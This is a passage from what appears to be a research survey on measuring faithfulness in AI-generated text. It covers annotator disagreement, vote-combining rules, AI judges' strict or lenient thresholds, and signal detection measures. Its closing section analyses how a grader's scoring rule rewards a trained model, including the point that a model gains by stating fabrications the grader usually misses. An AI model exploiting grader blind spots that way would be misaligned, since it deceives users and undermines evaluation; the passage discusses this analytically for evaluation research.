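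| 60% | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| 40% | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

Under majority rule, a claim has an even chance of passing when half of all readers accept it. Under unanimity, the same chance requires acceptance by 79% of readers for a panel of three and 87% for a panel of five. Adding readers makes a majority verdict more reliable, but it makes unanimity stricter because each new reader might object.

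The gap between majority and unanimous voting grows when one rejected claim fails the whole answer. If an answer has ten claims, each of which 90% of readers would accept, and the votes are independent, it passes about 75% of the time when a majority of three readers decides each claim. It passes only 4% of the time when all three must accept every claim.

Both rules can occur in the same benchmark. AggreFact-CNN, one of the collections of labelled summaries that Zhang and colleagues studied, combines several older datasets. Summaries from one of them, SummEval, count as faithful only if every annotator gave them the top score for consistency. Summaries from another, FRANK, count as faithful if a majority of annotators found no error. Two summaries on which annotators split the same way could therefore get opposite labels.

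A benchmark can also combine labels more leniently for sentences than for answers. For part of the data in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), two annotators labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more voted, and another two voted if there was still no clear majority. An annotator who objected to a sentence could therefore be outvoted. The whole answer then received the strictest label given to any of its sentences, so one rejected sentence was enough to fail it.

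### Keeping the votes or fixing the rules

Plank (2022) argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that designers should keep the individual votes. A single label makes sense for questions on which people nearly always agree, such as whether a photograph contains a bird. It makes less sense when someone answers "Everything ok?" with "I'm just mad at my agent", because readers can reasonably differ over whether that means yes. A majority label is the same whether the vote was 51–49 or unanimous. Some designers discard disputed items, but this wastes data, and models trained only on the rest can perform worse.

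Plank asks researchers to publish every annotator's label and to test how closely a model's predictions match the spread of human answers. She concedes there was little evidence on how best to train models on such data. Training directly on individual votes had shown more promise for images than for language, and most papers proposing new methods still tested them against single labels.

If a benchmark records the share of readers who accept each inference, a grader's users can choose their own threshold. When 60% of readers accept "their son", someone summarising chats for friends can count it as supported, while a hospital can require 95% for claims about patients. But someone still has to choose a threshold before the grader can pass or fail anything.

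The alternative is to decide in advance which reading is right and tell annotators to apply it. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call this prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, people give their own judgment. Röttger and colleagues don't consider either approach better in general. They object to datasets that follow neither approach, because the labels then show neither the range of opinion nor one consistent view.

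Prescriptive annotation suits a company that needs its software to behave consistently. Anyone can read the guidelines and argue with them, and disagreement between annotators is useful because it means that someone misapplied a guideline or that the guideline is unclear. But no set of guidelines covers every case, and whoever writes them may ignore minority views. Descriptive annotation can take dozens or hundreds of people per item to represent a population, and a designer cannot easily tell an unusual opinion from a mistake.

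Röttger and colleagues tested how much guidelines matter by having three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement within each group with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when everyone agrees. Kappa was 0.20 in the group that gave personal opinions, 0.15 in the group that had only a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 in the group that had detailed guidelines.

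The third group is the most relevant to grading faithfulness, because graders' instructions are often just a short definition, such as accepting what the source "trivially" entails. The experiment suggests that such a definition may do little to make annotators agree. Guidelines may also work less well for judging inferences than for judging hate speech, since Kalouli and colleagues' students agreed only about 73% of the time even with detailed guidelines.

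Annotators who follow guidelines can also agree on a label without sharing an opinion. A guideline could tell them to reject any family relationship that the text does not state. They would then agree to reject "their son", even if some of them are sure that Johnny is the couple's son.

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record, as they work, which guideline produced each label, since most projects lose this information. If a developer later decided that the rule on family relationships was too strict, they could find the labels that depended on it and review only those.

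Some of the apparent disagreement may come from forcing people to choose one answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separate three influences on a vote: how the person reads the item, whether they make a mistake, and which option they pick when several seem reasonable. Suppose 30% of readers think only "supported" is reasonable for a claim, 20% think only "unsupported" is, and the other half consider both reasonable. If that half are lenient and vote "supported", 80% of readers accept the claim, but if they are cautious and vote "unsupported", only 30% do. A majority of three readers would then accept the claim 90% of the time in the first case and 22% in the second, although each person reads the text the same way in both. Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting people select every answer they consider reasonable.

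### Mistakes and legitimate readings

Keeping every vote also keeps annotators' mistakes. In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) developed a way to find these mistakes by asking annotators to review the reasons given for the labels. Four annotators with training in computational linguistics labelled 500 pairs from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI. They could choose more than one label but had to write a one-sentence explanation for each, which produced 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each made sense for its label.

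A label counts as a mistake if nobody who chose it still accepts their own explanation for it. In one example, annotators compared the claim that preprints can cost as much as $5 with a text stating that newspapers might charge only 5 or 6 cents for each one. One annotator thought the text supported the claim, and another thought it contradicted the claim because 5 or 6 cents is not $5. Both later rejected their own explanations. Two others noted that the text gives only the low end of the price, and they stood by that explanation.

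Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tried a peer-based test, which keeps an explanation if at least two of the other three annotators accept it. They measured agreement with a version of Krippendorff's alpha for annotators who may choose several labels.

| Labels counted | Distinct labels on the 500 pairs | Labels per pair | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All original labels | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those whose own authors still accepted them | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
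| Those that peers accepted | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Annotators withdrew 129 of the 878 labels (about 15%). The paper also reports self-identified errors in 188 pairs (37.6%). That figure presumably includes any pair for which someone rejected one of their own explanations, since 129 withdrawn labels cannot account for errors in 188 pairs. Mistakes were common by either count, but many pairs still had more than one label that annotators were willing to defend as their own.

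The rise in agreement is partly automatic, especially under the peer test, which removes labels that other people reject. Having annotators review their own reasons is a better way to detect mistakes, but it depends on how readily they change their minds. A stubborn annotator could keep defending a bad reading. Two of the three peers accepted the explanation about 5 or 6 cents, so the annotator who wrote it may have given up a defensible reading after seeing a better one.

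People were often unwilling to give up the label "neutral". Reviewers rejected 153 explanations for that label, but in 92 cases only the peers objected and the author stood by the explanation. Someone who rejects "their son" because the messages don't mention it would probably also stand by that judgment. Self-review would keep that reading, but the peer test would reject it if the other annotators were more lenient.

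The results also show that being in the minority is a poor sign that a label is wrong. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how likely they were to be errors and scored each ranking by average precision, where random guessing scores 14.7. Ranking by how few of ChaosNLI's 100 crowd workers had chosen a label scored 32.5. Ranking by how many explanations the three peers accepted scored 46.5. Three people who read the reasons therefore helped identify errors better than 100 votes without reasons, although the peers had the advantage of judging the same explanations that their writers would later keep or reject.

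### A separate label for ambiguous claims

Another option is to accept that some sentences have no single correct label. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, call a summary ambiguous if, given the document, readers can correctly interpret it in more than one way and those interpretations lead to different verdicts. Professional linguists checked 770 sentences from meeting summaries. Two experts then reviewed their work and made the final decisions, labelling 131 sentences (17%) as ambiguous.

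Ding and colleagues put fewer than 1% of VeriGray's sentences in their Ambiguous category. The different documents may explain some of the gap, but Koupaee and colleagues' category is also much broader. It has 16 types in three main groups, one of which covers conclusions that the reader cannot trace directly to the document. In one example, a boy's parents rescue him from a pit before the emergency services arrive, and the summary adds that they "jumped in". As with "their son", the doubt is about whether the document supports the phrase, not what it means.

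This group accounted for 29% of the ambiguous sentences. Another 29% involved the meaning of words or sentence structure, such as whether a "converted trawler" is a "fishing boat". About a third involved context, such as when a summary moves a remark about some medical uses of cannabis so that it seems to apply to all of them.

Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, was about 0.73 for the final labels. But those labels came after the experts' review, so the figure doesn't show how often two linguists working alone would agree.

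Koupaee and colleagues propose removing ambiguous cases before scoring graders, so that a grader doesn't lose marks for choosing one reasonable interpretation over another. When they did this, the AI judges they tested agreed more closely with the gold labels. Dagan and colleagues had already improved agreement in their contest by discarding disputed pairs. This is fair to the graders, but a benchmark that discards all ambiguous sentences can't show which models produce the most of them unless it reports their number separately.

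### Errors that annotators miss

Votes and ambiguity labels deal with claims that annotators have noticed, but annotators may overlook an error in a long answer. Cecil and Freedman (2026) studied this problem in *Beyond Majority Vote*, using chatbots' answers to medical questions. They checked whether the answers were factually correct, not whether a source supported them, but both tasks require finding small errors in long texts.

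Medical professionals, students and AI researchers first rated each answer as a whole and then checked it section by section. When several people checked a section that made claims, they all agreed 77% of the time, nearly always that there was no error. They unanimously found an error in six of 1,741 sections. Cecil and Freedman then had GPT-5 look for errors and sent 834 sections, mostly those where people disagreed with each other or with GPT-5, to medical experts and fact-checkers recruited through Prolific, an online platform. A first-pass annotator had found only about 20% of the errors, judging by these reviewers' verdicts.

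Majority voting makes this worse. If each of three annotators independently notices 20% of the errors, a majority vote will catch only about 10% of them, while failing a section whenever any annotator objects would catch 49%. Requiring unanimity before a claim passes therefore catches errors that most readers didn't see, but it also rejects inferences that some readers consider reasonable. The designers can't catch those extra errors without also rejecting such inferences unless someone reviews the objections.

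The errors missing from the original labels made GPT-5 look like a poor detector. When Cecil and Freedman used only the labels on which all first-pass annotators agreed, 2% of the errors GPT-5 reported counted as real. After the experts or fact-checkers reviewed the disputed sections, 90% did. A developer with only the original labels would have rejected a useful detector because nearly all its reports looked like false alarms.

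The second figure is probably somewhat generous. The reviewers saw comments from GPT-5 and the first-pass annotators, which could have swayed them, and some reviewers counted faulty citations or missing information as errors, although these were not errors under the first-pass instructions. Cecil and Freedman also left out sections on which the reviewers disagreed. GPT-5 did worse on new runs whose findings nobody had reviewed, though it still found far more errors than an individual annotator.

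The review did not settle the correct labels either. Pairs of medical experts agreed on 81% of the sections they both saw, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.05. Nearly all the sections in this group seemed to contain errors, so two people who almost always answered "error" would agree about as often by chance. In 12% of their first judgments, the experts said they needed to do more research.

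The same problem appeared in MedExpert, an existing dataset of medical answers. Medical experts confirmed an error in 78% of the sections where GPT-5 had found one and the original annotators had not. MedExpert wasn't designed to record some of these errors, such as those in minor claims unlikely to harm anyone, so the annotators weren't at fault for all of them.

### One bad sentence in a good summary

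Annotators' overall ratings were a poor guide to the errors within an answer. In Cecil and Freedman's data, the correlation between an answer's rating and its share of faulty sections was only −0.39. When an answer had just one or two sections and all of them were faulty, annotators most often rated it "fully accurate". They may have missed the errors, or noticed them and decided they didn't matter much.

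Zhang and colleagues use the term Averaging Bias for cases where annotators forgive an unfaithful sentence in an otherwise good summary. To test for it, they had five AI judges rate each sentence as 1 for faithful or 0 for unfaithful, and checked whether the human labels correlate more closely with the minimum or the mean of these ratings. The minimum follows the strict rule that one unfaithful sentence fails the whole summary.

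If annotators follow the strict rule and the AI judge makes no mistakes, the minimum matches the human label every time and the correlation is 1. The mean correlates less well because it gives different scores to summaries that should all fail, such as 0.67 when one sentence in three is bad and 0.33 when two are. If the mean correlates with the labels at least as well as the minimum, the annotators probably didn't follow the strict rule.

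Mistakes by the judge could produce the same result. A single false alarm in an eight-sentence summary changes the minimum from 1 to 0 but lowers the mean only to 0.875. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated what share of sentences a judge could get wrong before the test became unreliable. The limit was 17.5% for AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other, and there was no limit below 50% for DiverSumm and HaluEval. They labelled 492 sentences by hand and estimated that the judges got between 10% and 29% wrong, which was under the limit in every case.

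They also looked for summaries labeled "faithful" that contained a sentence all five judges rejected. A team member compared up to 25 of these summaries per benchmark with their sources.

| Benchmark | Judges for which the mean fitted the labels better | "Faithful" summaries with a sentence all five judges rejected | Rejected sentences that the reviewer confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
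| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |

The mixed results on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm are hard to interpret. On DiverSumm, the minimum did better with one judge (0.46 against 0.41) and the mean did much better with another (0.29 against 0.15). Zhang and colleagues simulated annotators who passed any summary that was at least half right. Even when these annotators supplied 40% of the labels on DiverSumm, the two correlations were equal for a perfect judge. A small gap therefore neither rules out Averaging Bias nor strongly supports it.

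The two benchmarks with clear results also have weaknesses. HaluEval's labels don't come from annotators. It treats the reference summaries of news articles as faithful and uses ChatGPT to write unfaithful versions, so errors in the "faithful" summaries show that this assumption was wrong. In AggreFact-Other, the reviewer set aside 54% of the sampled sentences as unclear or as fragments. Only about 4% of the sampled summaries then contained both good and bad sentences, and only such summaries can show whether the labels follow the minimum sentence rating or the mean. With two of the judges, the labels even correlated better with the highest sentence rating than with the mean.

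The judges' error rates are also uncertain because the hand-labelled samples were small. On AggreFact-CNN, the 95% confidence intervals for all five judges extend above the limit of 17.5%, so the correlations alone are weak evidence that annotators average.

The manual review is more convincing because it found definite errors in summaries that people had passed. One summary put Barcelona six points ahead, while the article said their manager was six games from winning the title. But the reviewer labeled only the sentences that the judges had rejected, and so knew which ones were suspect. Some of the confirmed cases were also leftover web text, such as an invitation to click for more football news, which annotators might reasonably have ignored.

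Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern within sentences. They split about 10,000 human-labeled sentences into claims, roughly five per sentence, and the mean claim score fitted the labels better than the minimum for all five judges on both datasets. Annotators had passed one sentence in which only the number of a council resolution was wrong. However, the reviewer confirmed an error in only 9 of 20 cases where all five judges had rejected a claim, so the judges were often too strict with individual claims. Even some of the confirmed errors are debatable. For example, one source asks what will happen to a catalog, and the summary says there may be a battle over who owns it, which an annotator could have accepted as a reasonable guess.

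Asking annotators to mark the exact words they object to would show whether they had noticed an error. *HotelCheckSpan* (Schmidtova, Dusek and Mahamood, 2026) does this for summaries of hotel descriptions, with the labels Incorrect, Misleading and Not Checkable. Annotators who agreed about a whole example often disagreed about which words were wrong or what kind of error they contained. If one person fails a summary because it calls the hotel "charming" and another fails it because it puts the beach too close, their labels match even though neither has confirmed the error the other found.

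Such detailed work is hard to do well. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), an earlier study by the same team, crowd workers did a disappointing job of marking passages, but the team still used their labels to test AI judges because it couldn't label enough examples itself.

### Why agreement with people can favour lenient graders

Developers usually choose an automated grader by how often it agrees with human labels. Suppose 60 of 100 summaries are entirely faithful, 20 have one unfaithful sentence that annotators missed, and 20 have errors that annotators caught. A grader that finds every error fails 40 summaries and agrees with the human labels 80% of the time. A grader that misses the same errors as the annotators agrees 100% of the time, so the developer would choose it even though it passes half of the faulty summaries.

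Zhang and colleagues warn that a grader can rank first by averaging as people do instead of checking more strictly. This warning doesn't depend on Averaging Bias being the right explanation, because the same problem arises if annotators overlook the errors.

Agreement with human labels can also favour lenient graders when the labels measure factual correctness, because a grader that rejects true but unsupported details then appears wrong. When Valjakka and colleagues removed such details from answers that an AI judge had checked for faithfulness, the judge's false-positive rate against the correctness labels fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. Collecting more votes on factual correctness would not have removed this difference.

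The rule for combining judgments can also favor strict graders. Under SummEval's rule, a summary fails if even one annotator gives it less than the top score. A strict grader would agree with these labels more often than a lenient one, including on summaries that most annotators considered fully consistent.

A single label can mislead even when annotators make no mistakes. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial AI models judge whether comments were toxic. The model they would have chosen by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for comments with more than one reasonable rating. Toxicity is probably more a matter of opinion than textual support is, so the loss might be smaller for faithfulness. A developer can check for the problem by having someone read cases where a grader and the gold label disagree before counting them against the grader.

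## Where AI graders draw the line

Two AI graders can report error rates that differ almost fourfold for the same answers. Whether an AI judge treats an inference as faithful or fabricated depends on its instructions, the task and the model used. NLI classifiers tend to be too strict because they miss many implied entailments, but AI judges can be too strict or too lenient.

### Two judges for the same clinical notes

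In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write clinical notes from 100 anonymised conversations between doctors and patients. An AI judge checked the notes under two set-ups. In the first, its prompt told it to reject any claim that "was not directly stated in the conversation". In the second, it could also accept "a medically reasonable inference that a trained clinician would draw". The average hallucination rate it measured fell from 35.2% to 9.1%. Human reviewers put the rate at 10.4%.

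The study sorts claims into five tiers, which the table illustrates with its examples from one patient's case.

| Tier | Type of claim | Example | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct statement | The patient reports a rash from penicillin, and the note lists the allergy | Accepts | Accepts |
| 2 | Paraphrase, or another name for the same drug | The patient takes Zestril, and the note lists lisinopril | Rejects | Accepts |
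| 3 | Clinical inference | The note diagnoses peptic ulcer disease from the symptoms and history | Rejects | Accepts |
| 4 | Speculation without any basis | A family history of colorectal cancer | Rejects | Rejects |
| 5 | Contradiction | An allergy to sulfonamides, when the patient named only penicillin | Rejects | Rejects |

The first judge rejected even synonyms, such as "emesis" where the conversation used "vomiting". Strict logical entailment allows synonyms, so part of the drop from 35.2% to 9.1% comes from fixing a bad prompt and is unrelated to inference. The paper doesn't report how large that part is.

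The two judges disagree about inference in tier 3. The patient has burning stomach pain, has taken ibuprofen almost every day for six months, and thinks his father had ulcers. The doctor orders tests and never names a diagnosis, but the note lists peptic ulcer disease. Vachhani and colleagues consider such working diagnoses a normal and necessary part of a clinical note. Tang and colleagues want medical systems to make only unequivocal statements, and the ulcer diagnosis would fail that test because acid reflux could also explain the pain.

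Each position is reasonable for a different kind of reader. A doctor expects working diagnoses in the assessment section and can correct them, whereas an insurer might take "peptic ulcer disease" as established. The case is harder to judge because the study's list of tiers gives the diagnosis as "likely", while the note omits that word.

The tiers also have no place for a weak inference, because tier 3 is for inferences that a clinician would draw and tier 4 is for claims with no basis at all. The sample note records a smoking history of 15 pack-years (a pack-year is a pack a day for a year). The patient said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years, so the note assumes he smoked about a pack a day. It also gives his age as 54, which neither he nor the doctor mentions, although it could have come from his chart. The published comparison of the two judges doesn't cover either claim.

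Vachhani and colleagues changed more than the definition of support between the two set-ups. The second judge also received entries from a medical knowledge base of clinical terms, diagnoses and drug names. It had to look for evidence in all four sections of the note's facts and follow a five-step procedure that made "hallucinated" the verdict of last resort. Any of these changes could have lowered the hallucination rate. The researchers work for Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software and benefits if fewer statements in AI-written notes count as errors.

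The similar rejection rates, 9.1% and 10.4%, don't show that the judge and the reviewers rejected the same claims. Suppose reviewers reject 10 of 100 claims and the judge rejects 9. If all 9 are among the reviewers' 10, the two agree on 99 claims. If none are, they agree on only 81, and the judge has missed every error the reviewers found. The study reports only averages for its human reviewers, so readers can't tell these cases apart.

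### Same instructions, different lines

Two AI graders given the same instructions can draw the line in different places. *SpatialChain* (Sousa, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models reason from what a photograph shows when they answer questions about it, such as whether there are kittens to the right of the bread. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6, used the same prompt to grade the reasoning of nine models against a list of the objects in each photograph and their positions. On average across the nine models, the Claude judge found poorly grounded reasoning behind 34% of correct answers, and the GPT judge behind 54%.

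The two judges still ranked the nine models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.88 (1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated). Someone choosing between models could therefore use either judge, but the two give very different estimates of how often a model's reasoning is ungrounded.

Judges can also mark more errors than people do, or fewer. In *Real-World Summarization*, two sets of crowd workers marked 320 and 315 errors in the same hotel summaries. GPT-4o marked 556, often for nonsensical reasons, and Google's Gemma 3 marked 178. OpenAI's o3-mini marked very few, but those were accurate. The crowd workers also marked too many, since experts who checked a sample of their marks found no real error in slightly over half. GPT-4o's excess is therefore even larger than the comparison with crowd workers suggests.

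When the hotel team then asked the models to be more lenient and showed them an example of a correct summary, the models marked more errors than before. This seems unusual. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) studied judges that decide whether an AI agent has broken a safety policy. When they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge, nearly all from unsafe to safe.

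But the same judges also changed some verdicts when Weng and colleagues rewrote the policies without altering their meaning, which three annotators confirmed. The share of verdicts that changed was up to 9.1 percentage points higher than when the original prompt was run again. For three of the four judges, the rewrite that changed the most verdicts moved the exceptions into a section at the front. For a larger judge, GPT-5.6-sol, the rewrites changed no more verdicts than rerunning the original prompt did. Safety policies differ from definitions of support, so the figures may not apply to both, but a benchmark's designers would be wise to check whether reorganising their guidelines changes the scores.

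One judge can be both too strict and too generous on the same task. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) describes a judge that marked down inferences about a speaker's attitude because they were "not explicitly stated", although human raters found them accurate. It also gave top marks to responses that repeated the topic of a remark and added almost no interpretation, which the human raters considered weak. These high marks are harder to call a mistake, because a thin restatement is still faithful, and the human raters may have marked it down for being unhelpful.

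### A judge that misses errors

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, built a judge called FaithJudge. To grade a summary from FaithBench, it uses nine other summaries of the same passage, together with the parts that human annotators marked and the labels they chose. Tamber and colleagues used o3-mini as the judge and found that it tends to report too few hallucinations.

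| Human label | Summaries | FaithJudge passed | FaithJudge rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 396 | 74 | 322 |
| Questionable | 67 | 29 | 38 |
| Benign | 84 | 50 | 34 |
| Consistent | 203 | 176 | 27 |

The judge missed 19% of the summaries with unwanted hallucinations and wrongly rejected 13% of the consistent ones. It was least predictable on the borderline labels, passing 60% of the benign summaries, whose additions are supported by common knowledge but not by the passage, and 43% of the questionable ones.

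Such a judge can report too many or too few hallucinations, depending on what it grades. In this test, unwanted summaries outnumbered consistent ones by almost two to one, so the judge's misses outnumbered its false alarms. With the same error rates on 1,000 summaries of which only 50 were bad, it would miss about 9 bad summaries but wrongly reject about 126 good ones, and so report a hallucination rate of 17% instead of 5%. The false-alarm rate would probably be lower on ordinary passages, because Bao and colleagues chose FaithBench's passages for their difficulty, but the judge could still report too many hallucinations.

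### Agreement beyond chance

In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, the benchmark of answers about places, Claude Fable 5.1 and a human annotator each labelled 2,203 claims as correct and based on the source, based on the source but wrong, correct outside knowledge (which the study calls recall), or hallucination. They agreed on 85% of the claims.

That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have agreed by luck. Two graders who each accept 90% of claims at random will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

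$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of claims on which the graders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in the same proportions as before. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the geography study it was 0.685, meaning that the judge and the annotator achieved a little over two thirds of the possible agreement beyond chance. This value implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 52% of claims.

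The human annotator and the judge disagreed on 330 claims, and the judge gave the harsher label in 65% of those cases. The largest group of disagreements, 88 claims, was over whether a statement was an inference from the source or recall. Many of these statements were generic or hedged. For example, an answer based on a list of nearby shops included the claim that convenience stores offer limited fresh produce. The human annotator accepted this as an inference from the list, but the judge labeled it recall.

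Both labels are acceptable in this benchmark, but a grader that accepts only what the source supports would pass the claim under the first label and fail it under the second. The judge's reading is easy to defend because the list doesn't include what the shops sell.

In another 51 cases, the judge was more lenient than the annotator. Each answer had drawn a conclusion from a false claim. The annotator counted the conclusion as a misreading of the source, while the judge considered it separately from the claim and accepted it as recall. With only one human annotator, the study can't show whether the annotator's standard or the judge's was unusual. The choice of grader mattered little for comparing models, however, since the two graders' error rates had a rank correlation of 0.96.

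### Why people agree in one study and not in another

We can't expect an AI judge to match people closely if people don't match each other. In *GRACE*, two pairs of trained annotators labelled each step of a model's reasoning as faithful or unfaithful to a set of passages. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.82 on this label and 0.75 on the type of error. If both members of a pair label about 40% of steps unfaithful, a kappa of 0.82 means they agree on about 91% of all steps.

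Agreement was far lower in SpatialChain. Sousa and colleagues had six people score 198 pieces of reasoning for faithfulness, two to each piece. The rank correlation was only 0.44 between two people's scores and 0.49 between the Claude judge's scores and a person's. The judge agreed with people slightly better than they agreed with each other, but that doesn't make it reliable, because the people agreed so little.

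A rank correlation and a kappa measure different things, so 0.82 and 0.44 can't be compared exactly. GRACE's annotators made a yes-or-no decision, while Sousa and colleagues compared scores from 0 to 1, and two people can both approve of an answer but score it differently. The gap is still large enough to need further explanation.

Training is one possible explanation. GRACE's annotators learned to identify eight types of error, such as drawing a conclusion stronger than the premises allow or attaching a fact to the wrong person. SpatialChain's annotators used the rubric written for the AI judge. Röttger and colleagues' annotators agreed much more when they had detailed guidelines, but Kalouli and colleagues' students still disagreed about many inferences.

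The task itself probably matters as much. GRACE requires valid deduction, which excludes conclusions that are only probable, such as "their son". Readers disagree most often about conclusions of this kind. SpatialChain's annotators also had to give one score to a whole chain of reasoning, so they had to decide how much one bad step should count against an otherwise good chain, which is the difficulty behind Averaging Bias.

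The two teams also selected their material differently. GRACE removed questions that depend on hypothetical facts, which eliminated more than half the questions from two exam datasets, and let annotators set aside unsuitable reasoning. Sousa and colleagues included extra items near the middle of the judge's scale, where people are most likely to disagree. Some of GRACE's material was still difficult, because it used reasoning on which AI judges had disagreed.

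Carelessness can't fully explain SpatialChain's low figure, because the same people reached a rank correlation of 0.67 when they scored the same items for whether the final answer was correct. They found it harder to agree on what counts as faithful reasoning. Neither team changed taxonomy, training and task one at a time, for example by giving half of GRACE's annotators no taxonomy, so the effects of the three can't be separated.

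### A misplaced line or poor discrimination

A judge can disagree with people for two reasons. It may tell supported claims from unsupported ones quite well but demand too much or too little support before accepting them. Or it may be bad at telling them apart. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and psychologists later applied to perception, gives each problem its own measure. Let $H$ be the share of unsupported claims that a judge rejects and $F$ the share of supported claims that it rejects. Then

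$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination. $c$ gives the position of the line, and a lower value means that the judge rejects more readily.

Suppose careful reviewers find 80 supported and 20 unsupported claims in a set of 100, and three invented judges grade the same set.

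| Judge | Unsupported claims rejected (of 20) | Supported claims rejected (of 80) | Total rejected | Agreement with reviewers | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, strict line | 19 | 24 | 43 | 75% | 2.17 | −0.56 |
| B, lenient line | 12 | 2 | 14 | 90% | 2.21 | 0.85 |
| C, poor discrimination | 8 | 12 | 20 | 76% | 0.78 | 0.64 |

A and B separate supported from unsupported claims about equally well and differ mainly in how much support they require. If A required somewhat less, it could catch 17 of the unsupported claims while rejecting only about 10 supported ones. C would have to reject about 48 supported claims to catch that many unsupported ones. Yet C rejects exactly as many claims as the reviewers do, so its average looks perfect, and it agrees with them about as often as A does.

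If a grader draws the line in the wrong place, a new prompt can usually correct it. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applied these measures to 13 models that had to refuse unsafe requests and answer safe ones. Average $c$ was 0.30 with prompts that emphasised refusing and 0.55 with prompts that emphasised answering, and $c$ moved in the same direction for every model. Average $d'$ changed much less between types of prompt, and the direction of the change varied between models. More explicit instructions made models refuse more often without reliably improving their discrimination. Refusing a request is a different task from grading a claim, so this is evidence by analogy. It is also limited for the three most advanced models, which were tested on at most 30 requests per condition.

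Poor discrimination is harder to fix by rewording, but a prompt can help if it gives the judge information that it lacked, as FaithJudge does with annotated examples. Tamber and colleagues also tested o3-mini on the same summaries with a prompt from FACTS Grounding and no annotated examples. The published scores imply that it caught only about 44% of the unwanted summaries and wrongly rejected about 6% of the consistent ones, which gives a $d'$ of about 1.4 and a $c$ of 0.8. With the annotated examples, $d'$ rose to 2.0 and $c$ fell to 0.1, so the judge became less lenient and better at telling good summaries from bad. However, people must first annotate other summaries of every passage.

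GRACE's taxonomy seems to help AI judges too. When the prompt described the types of error, two models' F1 scores for finding unfaithful steps rose, one from 68.8 to 77.5 and the other from 68.7 to 74.6. F1 combines the share of unfaithful steps a judge catches with the share of its rejections that are correct. It can also rise because a judge has become stricter or more lenient, so these scores don't show how much of the gain came from getting better at telling faithful steps from unfaithful ones.

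Some apparent failures to tell inference from fabrication are really disagreements about the rules. The judge in the geography study was stricter than the annotator about general knowledge but more lenient about conclusions drawn from false claims. Making it stricter or more lenient overall would not bring the two into agreement, but adding an instruction on each point might. Instructions are less likely to help when a judge overlooks the relevant passage in a long source or doesn't know that Zestril is lisinopril, though a knowledge base can supply the drug name. To find out which problem a judge has, a developer needs human verdicts on individual claims. Average scores are not enough, because judge C would have matched the reviewers' average in the clinical notes study too.

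## What a scoring rule pays a model to say

Developers can use a grader's score as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scores well. The scoring rule then determines which claims raise the reward. Working through the rule shows when a model would score higher by saying less, copying its source or overreaching.

### The inclusion threshold

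Suppose an accepted claim earns 1 point, a rejected claim costs $c$ points, and leaving the claim out earns nothing. If the grader accepts the claim with probability $p$, including it earns $p - (1-p)c$ points on average. This is positive when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With no penalty, any claim that has some chance of acceptance is worth including. When the penalty is $c = 1$, that chance must exceed 50%, and when $c = 9$, it must exceed 90%. A claim with an 80% chance of acceptance gains 0.6 points on average when $c = 1$ and loses 1 point on average when $c = 9$.

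Here $p$ is the chance that the grader accepts the claim, which may differ from the chance that the claim is true or that the source supports it. A model gains by including fabrications that the grader usually misses, and loses by including sound inferences that the grader usually rejects.

A strict line lowers $p$, and a heavy penalty raises the threshold that $p$ must exceed. If 60% of readers accept "their son", a panel of three passes it 65% of the time under majority rule and 22% of the time under unanimity. The phrase is worth including under both rules when $c = 0.25$, which sets the threshold at 0.2, but only under majority rule when $c = 1$, and under neither when $c = 9$.

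A strict line mainly discourages inferences, because a direct restatement should pass anyway, whereas a heavy penalty discourages every claim the model is unsure of, including a date it may have misread in a long document.

The right penalty therefore depends on the judge. In the signal detection example, judge A had a strict line and judge B a lenient one. Suppose a model can distinguish supported claims from unsupported ones but can't otherwise predict the judge's verdict. The table shows which claims it should include.

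| Penalty $c$ | Threshold | Judge A, supported ($p = 0.70$) | Judge A, unsupported ($p = 0.05$) | Judge B, supported ($p = 0.975$) | Judge B, unsupported ($p = 0.40$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
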